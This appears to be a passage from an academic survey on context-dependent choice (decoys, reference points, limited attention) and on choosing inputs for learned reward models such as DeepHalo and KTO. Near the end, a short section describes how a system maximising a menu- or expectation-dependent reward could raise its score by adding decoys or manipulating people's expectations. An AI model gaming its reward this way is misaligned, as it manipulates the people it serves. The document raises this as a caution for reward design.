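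A narrower redescription does rule some choices out. Suppose there are three apples of different sizes, and we may label an apple only by whether it is the largest on the plate. The large apple is always the largest and the small one never is, but the medium one is the largest when the large one is missing. The medium apple therefore counts as two options, which makes four to rank. Rankings of these four produce 10 of the 24 possible patterns of choice. Six are the ordinary ones, and the polite guest who takes the second-largest apple is among the other four. But no ranking fits someone who chooses the small apple over the large one and the medium over the large one, yet takes the large one when all three are available.

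Sen and the philosopher John Broome disagree about how to set the limit. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. As Jullien explains, Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, such as having an apple, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes how the person came to have it. Sen allows preferences to depend on the menu, but he does not want to save consistency by including the menu in each option's definition. He calls such definitions "quite hopeless" for this purpose because they change whenever the menu does.

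Broome accepts redescription within limits. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he argues that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, since staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice's preferences form a cycle unless avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go, in which case staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

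Sen asks what reasons a person has for a choice, while Broome asks whether those reasons are good. Both can accept the guest who leaves the last apple. Broome's test would not count "the $33 gamble next to a worse gamble" as a separate option, because the presence of a gamble that nobody wants is no reason to prefer the $33 one. This test is too strict for predicting choices, since people may respond consistently to things that give them no good reason. Sen's approach helps with prediction only if the modeller knows the person's norms before seeing the choices. In practice, a modeller needs labels that depend on a few features chosen in advance and apply the same way to every menu, as "largest on the plate" does.

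### Inferring preferences when attention is limited

Masatlioglu and colleagues keep a single ranking and let attention vary. From a menu S, a person notices only some options, which they write as Γ(S), and takes the one she likes best among them. Without a restriction on Γ, this would fit any choices, because she might have noticed only what she took. They add one restriction:

if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without x) = Γ(S).

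Under this condition, removing an option she had not noticed does not change what she notices. Someone who reads only the first page of search results meets it, because the first page stays the same when an item on the third page disappears. So does someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

This restriction is enough to infer some preferences. The customer chooses oats when the shop has muesli, oats and bran, but chooses muesli when the bran sells out. Since her choice changed, what she noticed must have changed. Removing a product she hadn't noticed could not have caused that change, so she had noticed the bran. She chose the oats over it, so she prefers oats to bran.

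She takes bran when all four products are in stock and oats when the corn flakes sell out. By the same reasoning, she prefers bran to corn flakes, and therefore oats to corn flakes. Yet she never buys oats when corn flakes are in stock, and she buys corn flakes when those are the only two products. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging what is good for people directly from their choices, without a model of how they choose. By their criterion, she would be better off with corn flakes than with oats, which is the opposite of her true preference.

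We can infer less from the attraction effect. Someone who takes the $12 gamble from the pair and the $33 gamble from all three must prefer the $33 gamble to the decoy. But we cannot infer which of the two main gambles she prefers, because she may like the $33 gamble better and notice it only when the decoy is there, or like the $12 gamble better and overlook it when the decoy is there. If her choices satisfy WARP, we cannot infer any preferences, because she may have noticed every option or only the ones she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding evidence, such as eye-tracking, or a stronger assumption. For example, if we assume that she always notices at least two options, we can infer her whole ranking from her choices from pairs.

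Choices refute the model when the preferences inferred from them contradict each other. Suppose a customer takes oats when all four products are in stock, and bran when the corn flakes sell out. The model implies that she prefers oats to corn flakes. Suppose she also takes corn flakes from a shop with oats, corn flakes and bran, and bran when the oats sell out. The model then implies that she prefers corn flakes to oats, which contradicts the first inference. A contradiction requires at least four options. With three, only the choice from the full menu can reveal a preference, and any preference it reveals is for the option she took, so the model fits all 24 possible patterns of choice.

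### Inferring a reference point from choices

*Revealed (P)reference Theory* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2015) explains the attraction effect with a reference point that the modeller infers from the choices. As Freeman describes the model, a person ranks the options and also has a set of criteria, which for gambles could be the chance of winning and the size of the prize. On some menus, one of the options serves as a reference. She removes every option worse than the reference on any criterion, then takes the highest-ranked option that remains. On menus with no reference, she takes the highest-ranked option.

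Suppose she ranks the $12 gamble first, the $33 gamble second and the $30 decoy last. With only the first two on the menu and no reference, she takes the $12 gamble. When the decoy is added and becomes the reference, she rules out the $12 gamble because its prize is smaller than $30. The $33 gamble is at least as good as the decoy on both criteria, so she takes it.

If the menu shrinks but still contains the reference and the option she took, she must choose as if the reference were the same. We can therefore infer the reference from her choices. If either of the main gambles had been the reference on the full menu, it would also have been in the pair, and she would have taken the $33 gamble from the pair too. If there had been no reference, she would have taken the $12 gamble both times. So the decoy must have been the reference. We also learn that the $12 gamble is worse than the decoy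 on some criterion, but not which one.

The model does little to predict which option will be the reference on an entirely new menu. Lim's *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (2024) addresses this by assuming that a fixed order of the options determines the reference. Choices satisfy WARP across menus with the same reference. In Lim's version for risky choices, the reference is the safest option, and a safer reference makes people more cautious. If the $12 gamble counts as the safest of the three, adding the decoy leaves the reference unchanged, so the rule makes a testable prediction that nobody will switch to the $33 gamble.

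With three options and no ties, the 24 patterns of choice fall into four groups of six. The table shows which groups each model allows when the modeller sees only the choices.

| Choices from pairs | Choice from all three | PPE | Ok and colleagues | Lim | Limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a ranking | Top option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form a ranking | Second option | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
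| Form a ranking | Last option | No | No | No | Yes |
| Form a cycle | Any option | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the usual attraction pattern. PPE cannot produce it because of the Expansion condition, under which someone who takes the $12 gamble from each pair that includes it must also be willing to take it when all three options are available. Larry's switch between lotteries was possible under PPE because the lottery that changed his choice also beat his original choice in a direct comparison, which a decoy does not do.

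Freeman proves that, for any number of options, PPE and the model by Ok and colleagues overlap only when choices follow a ranking. So they explain entirely different departures from WARP, although both involve an unobserved reference point.

The polite guest is also in the second row. The model by Ok and colleagues fits his choices if the large apple is his reference, even though he is only being polite. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model's mechanism.

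### How large the effects are, and where they disappear

Experimenters usually compare the choices of two groups that see different menus, so they test conditions on choice probabilities. The most basic condition, regularity, is that adding an option cannot make people more likely to choose any of the original options. It is weaker than IIA, which requires the odds between the original options to stay the same. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Luce remarked that regularity was the only such condition that no data had yet contradicted. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found a violation, the attraction effect, using products described by two numbers, such as a beer's price and quality rating.

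In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. When the researchers added a third camera that was better and more expensive still, 57% chose the middle one, and the rest split about evenly between the other two.

The compromise effect can occur without violating regularity. Suppose the middle camera had stayed at 50%, with 25% each for the other two. The middle camera's odds against the cheapest one would have doubled, but no camera's share would have risen. A mixture of people with fixed rankings could produce these figures if a quarter of them ranked the most expensive camera first, the cheapest second and the middle one last. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) shows that ordinary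 mixtures can represent the compromise effect, while the attraction effect requires mixtures in which some weights are negative.

Some models also produce only one of the attraction and compromise effects. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a model that adds up an option's ranks on different attributes. The model can produce the attraction effect, but it never makes the compromise option the most popular choice, because an option that ranks second on two attributes has the same total as rivals that rank first on one and third on the other.

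The attraction effect depends heavily on how researchers present the options. In several experiments, Frederick and colleagues showed some people only numbers, while others saw a chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, or a television's picture quality as a photograph. The table gives the target's share of choices.

| Experiment | Format | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for about $200 or $500 (507 people) | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
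| | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 (791 people) | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

A significant attraction effect appeared in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that paired numbers with a picture or a verbal description. It appeared in none of the 27 tests where people could taste, touch or see something relevant about the options, or read a description of it without numbers.

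Several well-known demonstrations also failed to replicate. In one, with 59 business students, adding a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as a combined print and web subscription raised the share choosing the combination from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues repeated this with picnickers, adding the print-only option lowered the share from 26% to 23%. In another, adding a cheap pen to the options raised the share of people who would give up $6 for a good pen from 36% to 46%, but Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce that result with 518 people.

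Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the attraction effect occurs only when people easily see that the target beats the decoy and do not already strongly prefer one of the main options. Both conditions are reasonable, and a photograph can make the first harder to meet. But they mean that the effect should be less common in shops than in experiments with tables of numbers.

In the television experiment with photographs, the decoy seemed to make the target less popular, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. Similarly, adding a watery grape Kool-Aid reduced the share choosing normal grape over cherry from 53% to 39%. This may be because people associate the decoy's bad qualities with whatever resembles it, as when a spoiled clementine makes an orange look less appealing. The evidence is weak, however, because neither result quite reached statistical significance, and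 the television result did not recur in a follow-up with 4,033 people. Of the 27 tests that did not describe the options purely with numbers, only one showed a significant repulsion effect, which could easily happen by chance.

More recently, *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* examined a large set of wine purchases in the UK. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer. This tendency was stronger when a wine beat more of its rivals, and much weaker among people who bought wine often. The pattern fits the attraction effect, but buyers may also have chosen these wines simply because they were good value. These explanations are harder to separate in purchase records than in an experiment that adds a decoy and changes nothing else.

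### Predicting the direction before the choice

One way to predict the direction of the effect is to ask whether the decoy is a useful clue. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* reports that the attraction effect appears in proportion to how well the manipulated feature predicts the outcome people want. If options that beat a similar option usually turn out well, it makes sense to favour them. The decoy then affects choice partly by giving information, as the frog's legs do, so a modeller needs to know what people have learned from earlier choices.

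Li and colleagues offer a single model for attraction and repulsion. Each option has a fixed chance of a person noticing it. An arrow from one option to another means that noticing the first makes her consider the second. She then chooses the best available option she has considered, or nothing if she has considered none.

Suppose she notices each option half the time, independently of the others. If she prefers the target to its rival, she takes it 50% of the time when only those two are available. Now add a decoy that she likes least, with an arrow to the target. She considers the target if she notices either it or the decoy, which happens 75% of the time, so its share rises to 75%. This is an attraction effect, and it would be the same if the decoy had sold out but remained on display.

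If instead she prefers the rival, she chooses the target only when she both notices it and misses the rival, which happens 25% of the time. If the decoy has an arrow to the rival, she misses the rival only 25% of the time, and the target's share falls to 12.5%, a repulsion effect.

Li and colleagues prove that enough choice data can identify the ranking, the arrows and the chances of noticing each option. A modeller who has estimated these from other menus can therefore predict the direction on a new menu of the same options. But the model does not determine where the arrows of an unfamiliar decoy will point, so someone who draws them after seeing the result can explain either direction.

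Modellers can currently predict the direction of the effect only in some situations. If people compare two numbers per option, can easily see that the target beats the decoy, and have no strong prior preference, the target's share will probably rise. If they taste drinks or look at photographs, the best forecast is little or no change. The description of the context should therefore include the format of the options, just as it included the layout of the payoff table for salience theory. A modeller can predict the direction for the diner and the dinner guest from knowledge of kitchens or manners, but that knowledge does not apply to other menus.

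These are predictions about groups. Frederick and colleagues showed each person only one version of the menu, and the 16-point rise in the $33 gamble's share is a net figure that could reflect switches in both directions. To find out whether a particular person's response to decoys is stable, a researcher would have to offer her both menus, repeat them later, and check whether her response carries over to new decoys.

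## Choosing the inputs of a learned reward

A learned reward that gives each outcome a single score leaves out the context of the choice. A learned reward can reflect that context only if engineers supply the relevant parts as inputs, and more data won't make up for a missing input.

### Why one score per option is not enough

Loss-averse Larry chooses lottery p from a menu of p and q, but chooses q when the menu also includes a lottery r. Suppose a reward R assigns each lottery a single score, and we predict that he chooses the lottery with the highest score.

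- If Larry takes p from {p, q}, then R(p) > R(q).
- If he takes q from {p, q, r}, then R(q) > R(p).

No reward R satisfies both lines, however complicated it is, so replacing a list of three numbers with a neural network with billions of parameters doesn't help. The same argument applies to anyone who switches between two options when a third appears, such as the diner who switches from chicken to steak.

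Making the predictions random doesn't help. The Bradley–Terry formula and its extension to larger menus, known as the logit formula, satisfy IIA. The odds of p against q are

P(p) / P(q) = e^(R(p) − R(q)),

so they stay the same whatever else joins the menu.

If engineers have equal numbers of Larry's choices from the two menus, the best-fitting logit reward gives p and q the same score and r a very low one. It predicts that he is equally likely to choose p or q on both menus, although he always chooses the same way when given the same menu. Collecting only pairwise choices is no better. Larry's pairwise choices form a cycle, so with equal numbers from each pair, all three lotteries get the same score and every prediction is 50%.

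### What each model needs

Each model of context-dependent choice avoids this limit by adding inputs. The examples in the table use the same parameters as before.

| Model | What the reward takes as input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | The outcome | Tea scores 2 and coffee 1 on every menu |
| Loss aversion | The outcome and the reference point | Having a mug rather than no mug is worth 3 − (−6) = 9 to an owner and 6 − 0 = 6 to a chooser |
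| Kőszegi–Rabin | The whole lottery and the person's prior beliefs, plus a procedure that finds the equilibrium | Lottery r is worth 1,050 to Larry if he expected p, and −262.50 if he expected r |
| Salience | What every option pays in each state, and the probability of the state | With z = $0 and δ = 0.7, the sum for the risky Allais gamble is 167 if the gambles are independent and −0.9 if one draw decides both |
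| Menu effects | The whole menu | A decoy raises the log odds of the $33 gamble against the $12 gamble from −1.32 to about −0.53, if nobody takes the decoy |

For loss aversion with a known reference point, the engineer only has to record what the person had when she made each choice.

The Kőszegi–Rabin model requires much more information. If a person's expectations are fixed, the reward can still score each outcome separately and average the scores. But when she plans her choice, the lottery she picks is also the lottery she expects, so the value of winning nothing depends on what else she could have won. The reward must therefore take the whole lottery as an input, along with her beliefs about menus she might have faced. Even then, the reward gives only the nine utilities for Larry's three lotteries, and a separate procedure has to find the preferred personal equilibrium.

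In salience theory, the reward scores a comparison between options. Such a reward can produce cyclic preferences, as it did with the $8 payment and the two gambles, so a system that compares options two at a time may find no best one. The evidence also supports the theory's input, the joint payoffs, better than its formula. Participants in Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiments responded to which payoffs occurred together, but mostly in the direction opposite to the theory's prediction. An engineer would do better to supply the joint payoffs and the layout of the table as inputs, and let the data determine how they affect choice.

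### A utility that depends on the menu

Menu effects need the widest input, because any option may change the value of any other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from a general formula that marketing researchers introduced in 1985. The utility of option j on menu S is

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ v_j({k}) + Σ v_j({k, l}) + … + v_j(all the other options).

The first term is the option's intrinsic value. The first sum adds an effect for each other option k on the menu, the second adds an effect for each pair k and l, and so on up to a single effect for all the others together. The logit formula turns these utilities into choice probabilities. If all the effects are zero, each option has a fixed score again.

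Suppose shoppers first decide whether they want a cola, and those who do nearly always prefer Pepsi to Coke. When a shop has only Coke and 7-Up, each gets half the sales. When it also has Pepsi, Pepsi gets 49%, Coke 1% and 7-Up 50%. Coke's odds against 7-Up fall from 1:1 to 1:50, so adding Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's by ln 50, or about 3.9. Zhang and colleagues simulated shoppers like these, and their model recovered the effect from the simulated choices.

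The number of terms grows quickly. With ten options, each option has nine possible companions, which form 2⁹ = 512 sets, including the empty one, for a total of 10 × 512 = 5,120 terms. If companions only have effects individually, each option has one intrinsic value and nine effects, for a total of 100 terms. Adding the effects of pairs brings the total to 460.

The full formula can also fit any choice probabilities, as long as none is zero, because the modeller can set u_j(S) to the logarithm of the probability of choosing j from S. Like a list of past choices, it therefore rules nothing out. A formula with only single-option effects makes predictions. If adding a decoy to a menu of A and B doubles the odds of A against B, adding it to a menu of A, B and C must also double them. Testing this takes at least four options, because single-option effects can fit any nonzero probabilities when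 there are only three.

Zhang and colleagues treat the compromise effect as an effect of a pair, in which the cheapest and the most expensive camera together make the middle one more attractive. Choices among those three cameras could not establish this, because separate effects of individual cameras would fit those choices just as well.

### How DeepHalo limits the effects

DeepHalo is a neural network that lets the engineer set the order of the effects, meaning how many other options can jointly affect an option. It can describe each option by features such as price and travel time, so what it learns about one option can carry over to similar ones. The first layer averages information about all the options on the menu and uses the average to adjust the description of each option, which allows for single-option effects. The second layer does the same with the adjusted descriptions, which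 allows for effects of pairs. Each further layer raises the order by one, so an engineer who wants no effects beyond pairs uses two layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared models by the probability each assigned to real choices not used in fitting. The table shows the geometric mean of these probabilities for three datasets in which the models' only input was the set of available options.

| Choices | Ordinary logit | Single-option effects only | DeepHalo |
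|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Shopping trips in the San Francisco area | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Work trips in the San Francisco area | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

DeepHalo predicted best in all three cases, but single-option effects account for between 70% and 93% of its advantage over the ordinary logit, measured by logarithmic score. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to pairs fitted almost exactly as well as one with no limit, so effects of three or more options together seem to matter little there. However, this last comparison used only one dataset and measured fit to the training data.

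The limit has to be in place during fitting. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general network to artificial choices that contained only pair effects, then removed the network's higher-order effects. After that, its average loss, a measure of error, was 0.76, compared with 0.09 for DeepHalo limited to pairs. The general network had spread the pair effects across many complicated terms that partly cancelled each other out, so removing some of them left the rest inaccurate.

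With features included, DeepHalo also gave the best predictions for about 81,000 London journeys and 276,000 hotel choices on Expedia. The gains on Expedia were small. DeepHalo typically gave the chosen option a probability of 8.0%, compared with 7.6% for the best model without menu effects and 7.2% for the ordinary logit.

All these choices come from records, and nobody assigned the menus at random. A commuter without a car faces a different menu from one who has a car, and may also have different tastes. Some of the apparent effect of the menu may therefore come from differences in people's tastes.

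### Reference points in reward learning

Researchers tried to build reference points into reward learning well before DeepHalo. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) studied how to infer what an agent values from what it does. They applied a value function from prospect theory to the agent's surprise at each step, which is the reward it receives plus the value of its new situation, minus the value it had expected. In their experiments, they set the reference point to zero surprise. A gain is then anything better than the agent's running estimate, so the reference point is in effect an expectation formed from experience instead of a plan.

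Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on simulated agents in a grid and on simulated passengers deciding whether to accept a ride, using real prices and travel times from Washington. The fitted models closely reproduced the agents' behaviour. But the tests included no human choices, and the method took the rewards as known and estimated only how the agent weighed gains and losses.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked what people compare when they judge two short clips of behaviour. Engineers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose each step costs a delivery van 1, and the van starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so the usual model predicts an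 even split. Knox and colleagues instead propose that people prefer the clip with less regret:

regret = best possible total from the start − (total in the clip + best possible total from the end).

The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference into the logit formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. The reference point is the best the van could have done from where it started. In Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, by contrast, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option.

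Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people who had learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game. The regret model predicted these judgements modestly better than the total reward model, giving them a typical probability of 57% compared with 54%. Guessing would give 50%. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few judgements to learn from, but both models led to it when there were plenty.

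*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up this work with the opposite approach. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. The paper proposes training people and redesigning the interface so that their judgements fit a chosen formula, rather than looking for a formula that fits people. This amounts to choosing the frame and may make the judgements easier to model, but preference reversals are a reason to check whether a reward fitted with one interface predicts judgements made with another.

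### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

For language models, the best-known method of this kind is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. Each answer has an implied reward:

reward = log(probability that the model gives the answer / probability that an earlier, frozen version gives it).

The reference point is the average of this reward over all the answers the model might give, a quantity called the KL divergence. For a good answer, KTO tries to increase

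value = λ_D / (1 + e^(−β(reward − reference point))),

where λ_D is the weight on good answers and β controls how quickly the value levels off. For a bad answer, the signs of the reward and the reference point are swapped, and a second weight, λ_U, replaces λ_D.

Suppose λ_D is 1 and β is 0.1. If a good answer has a reward of 12 and the reference point is 5, its value is 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or 0.67. If the reference point rises to 12, the value falls to 0.5. The model therefore gains little by drifting generally from its earlier behaviour, and has to learn what makes the good answers good. The reference point is an average that would be slow to compute exactly, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from small batches by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt.

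"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also reinterprets Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier method that trains on pairs of answers, as using the answer the person rejected as its reference point. In the paper's tests, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 53.5% to 49.5%. This is evidence that the reference point helps training, but not that the people who rate answers use the same one.

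KTO borrows the shape of prospect theory's value function, but its treatment of losses departs further from psychology. By default, it gives good and bad answers equal weight. After adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, the reverse of loss aversion. They chose this range because it worked well on benchmarks, not by measuring anyone's λ. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving bad answers more weight.

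Later work has kept the same kind of reference point. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) extends KTO to speech synthesis by weighting the small units, or tokens, that make up an output. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO for code and uses the KL divergence as the reference point for a whole output. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that averages over the preferred answers in a batch.

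All these reference points come from the language model, whereas in the Kőszegi–Rabin model the reference point comes from the beliefs of the person judging. Someone who expected a two-line reply may mark a good two-page answer as bad, but KTO would use the same reference point whatever they expected.

### Scoring the alternatives as well

Another recent approach scores an outcome together with what would have happened under the alternatives. For example, a physician may consider a death caused by an experimental drug worse than a death the drug would have prevented. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study such counterfactual utilities in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Regret theory uses the same kind of utility.

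Critics have objected that counterfactual utilities can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three independent lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Someone who wants the best chance of getting the higher amount chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In each pair, the chosen lottery pays more with probability 5/9.

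Koch and colleagues reply that the cycle depends on how one describes the options. If "the first lottery when the second is the alternative" counts as a different option from "the first lottery when the third is the alternative", the choices fit a ranking. Sen and Broome disagreed about this kind of redescription, and it needs limits here for the same reason.

Another option is to score each lottery by comparing it with a fixed list of lotteries, including ones that are not on the current menu. Each lottery then has the same score on every menu, so choices satisfy WARP. In the example, each lottery's expected number of wins against the other two is 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. But changing the list can reverse the preference between two lotteries that are on it, so the list becomes another input.

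Like salience theory, most counterfactual utilities need the joint distribution of outcomes. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody observes the outcome the other would have produced. A utility that adds a separate term for each treatment's outcome avoids the problem, but it cannot represent salience because it ignores which outcomes occur together.

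A group's choices can also form a cycle when no member's do, as with Guala's hiring committee. Engineers who compare AI systems usually pool judgements from many people, whose rankings may differ. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, therefore drop the single score. For each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users, they estimate how often people prefer each system to each of the others. They treat the results as a game in which two players each pick a system, and a player does better the more often people prefer her pick to the other player's. The solution gives each system a probability, and every system with a probability above zero counts as a winner.

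For Larry's choices between pairs, this method would give each lottery a probability of one third. That is a fair summary of a cycle, but it doesn't predict that he takes q when all three lotteries are available. Ma and colleagues allow the result for a pair to differ from menu to menu, but then combine the menus, in the simplest case by averaging, so the final result doesn't show each menu's effect separately.

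### Predicting choices and choosing what to maximise

A reward that predicts people's choices may still be a bad one for a system to maximise. In an example from Knox and colleagues, people judge clips of equal length by total reward. Rewards of −1 per step and +1 per step then predict the same judgements, because each adds the same amount to every clip. But a van that maximises the first reward drives to its destination as fast as it can, while one that maximises the second never arrives, because arriving would end the reward.

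In another of their examples, a safe action brings 0, and a risky one is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a win. If people always prefer the clip with the higher reward, they rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Both values predict every judgement correctly, but the risk is worth taking only if the win is worth 11.

Adding the right context inputs can improve predictions, but a system that controls those inputs can use them to raise its score. A shop's recommendation system with a menu-dependent reward could raise the $33 gamble's score by listing a worse gamble beside it. In the mug example, getting a mug is worth 3 to someone who counted on having it and 6 to someone who did not. A system that maximised this reward could double its score by keeping people from expecting the mugs it was about to give them, even though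 each person would get the same mug either way. People's choices alone are not enough to determine whether the extra pleasure of the surprise should count.

A utility that describes reasonable choices in one setting can also be disastrous in another. Koch and colleagues discuss a judge who can release an arrestee or set cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, 6/7 would avoid it under bail, and the two outcomes are independent. Bail then prevents a rearrest in 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might give prevented rearrests half weight. The benefit of bail then counts as 3/42, which is less than the harm of 5/42, so she releases the arrestee.

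The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil used the same numbers for a game of Russian roulette, in which a player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. A player with the judge's utility picks the more dangerous gun. An engineer who fitted a reward to the judge's decisions would have to include the setting among its inputs. Otherwise, a system that maximised the reward could also pick the more dangerous gun.

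## Collecting data, checking the fitted reward and deciding what it should serve

Giving a reward the right inputs only helps if those inputs vary in the data. If everyone compares two answers at a time on the same screen, engineers cannot estimate from the data how a third answer or a different screen would change people's choices. They therefore have to decide which contexts the reward should cover before they collect any choices.

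### Which data identify which part of the function

| What the engineer wants to learn | Choices that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| How much people like each option in one setting | Pairs, in that setting |
| Whether people who like one option tend to like another | Best of three |
| Menu effects | The same person's choices with and without the extra option |
| The effect of ownership | The same choice after a coin toss decides what each person owns |
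| The effect of expectations | The same choice after different probabilities, recorded in advance |
| The effect of joint payoffs | The same lotteries with their payoffs rearranged and the number of columns fixed |
| Stability | The same choice again after a delay |

The second row comes from *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025), which studies a model where people's utilities for the options follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. Different correlations can produce the same choices from pairs but different choices from larger menus. Suppose a sushi bar serves sea urchin and two kinds of tuna, and diners split evenly over every pair. If their tastes for the three are unrelated, each gets a third of the orders when all three are available. If half the diners prefer either tuna to sea urchin and the other half prefer sea urchin to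 either tuna, sea urchin gets half the orders and each tuna gets a quarter.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many versions of the model fit any set of pairwise probabilities. Choices from every set of three determine the utilities' averages and correlations, apart from their arbitrary zero and unit. The number of observations their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and halving the error takes about four times as many observations. They prove that no method can do much better.

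In simulations where options were equally liked on average and tastes were strongly correlated, the model fitted to best-of-three choices used a person's ranking of four options to predict her choice between two others, and was right 79% of the time. The model fitted to pairs was right 50% of the time. On real sushi rankings, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, the pairs model 65% and an ordinary logit 66%. On jokes and films, the best-of-three model did about as well as the logit. The correlations can still matter for what a system offers. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit picked two kinds of tuna, while the best-of-three model picked one kind of tuna and sea urchin.

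Best-of-three data alone do not identify menu effects. In the model, each person's utilities stay the same whatever is on the menu, so every departure from IIA must come from differences between people. A violation of regularity, such as the attraction effect, would rule out that explanation. Without such a violation, the engineer needs the same person's choices from both menus to tell menu effects from differences between people.

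Expectations are harder to study because a choice alone doesn't reveal them. Suppose a shop's log shows that a shopper saw a pair of shoes at $80 and left. She may value them at $70, or she may value them at $100 and have hoped to get them free with a voucher. Asking her afterwards what she expected is less reliable than asking before, since by then she knows the price. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods may learn misleading rewards when the records omit something the decision-maker saw. Their algorithm, which they tried on data that included intensive-care treatment, estimates how much could be missing. This estimate can alert an engineer to the problem, but it can't recover the missing information.

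Variety also helps inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what someone does rather than from comparisons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to results. This holds even if the data do not fully determine the reward.

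### A study that varies menu, ownership and expectation

A small experiment could separate three of these effects with lottery tickets. One ticket gives a 73% chance of $12 and the other a 28% chance of $33, the gambles for which Frederick and colleagues found an attraction effect. Three coin tosses set the context for each participant:

- *Ownership.* She receives one of the two tickets at the start.
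- *Expectation.* She learns that her choice has a 10% chance of counting. Otherwise she leaves with a default ticket, which may or may not be the one she holds.
- *Menu.* She chooses between the two tickets, or from three, where the third gives a 28% chance of $30.

If η is 1 and λ is 3, the Kőszegi–Rabin model predicts that a person will take whichever ticket is the default. If she expected the $12 ticket, the $12 ticket is worth 4.03 to her and the $33 ticket −2.89. If she expected the $33 ticket, the $12 ticket is worth −5.29 and the $33 ticket −4.07. The 10% chance that her choice counts is too small to change the prediction. If ownership sets the reference point instead, the same calculation implies that she will keep whichever ticket she holds.

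| Ticket she holds | Default ticket | Choice if ownership matters | Choice if expectations matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| $12 | $33 | $12 | $33 |
| $33 | $12 | $33 | $12 |
| $33 | $33 | $33 | $33 |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the two rules, and an experiment would never produce those rows if it always let people keep what they held. The $30 ticket should make no difference under either rule, because it is worse than the $33 ticket whatever the reference point is. If including it changes people's choices, the reward must also depend on the menu.

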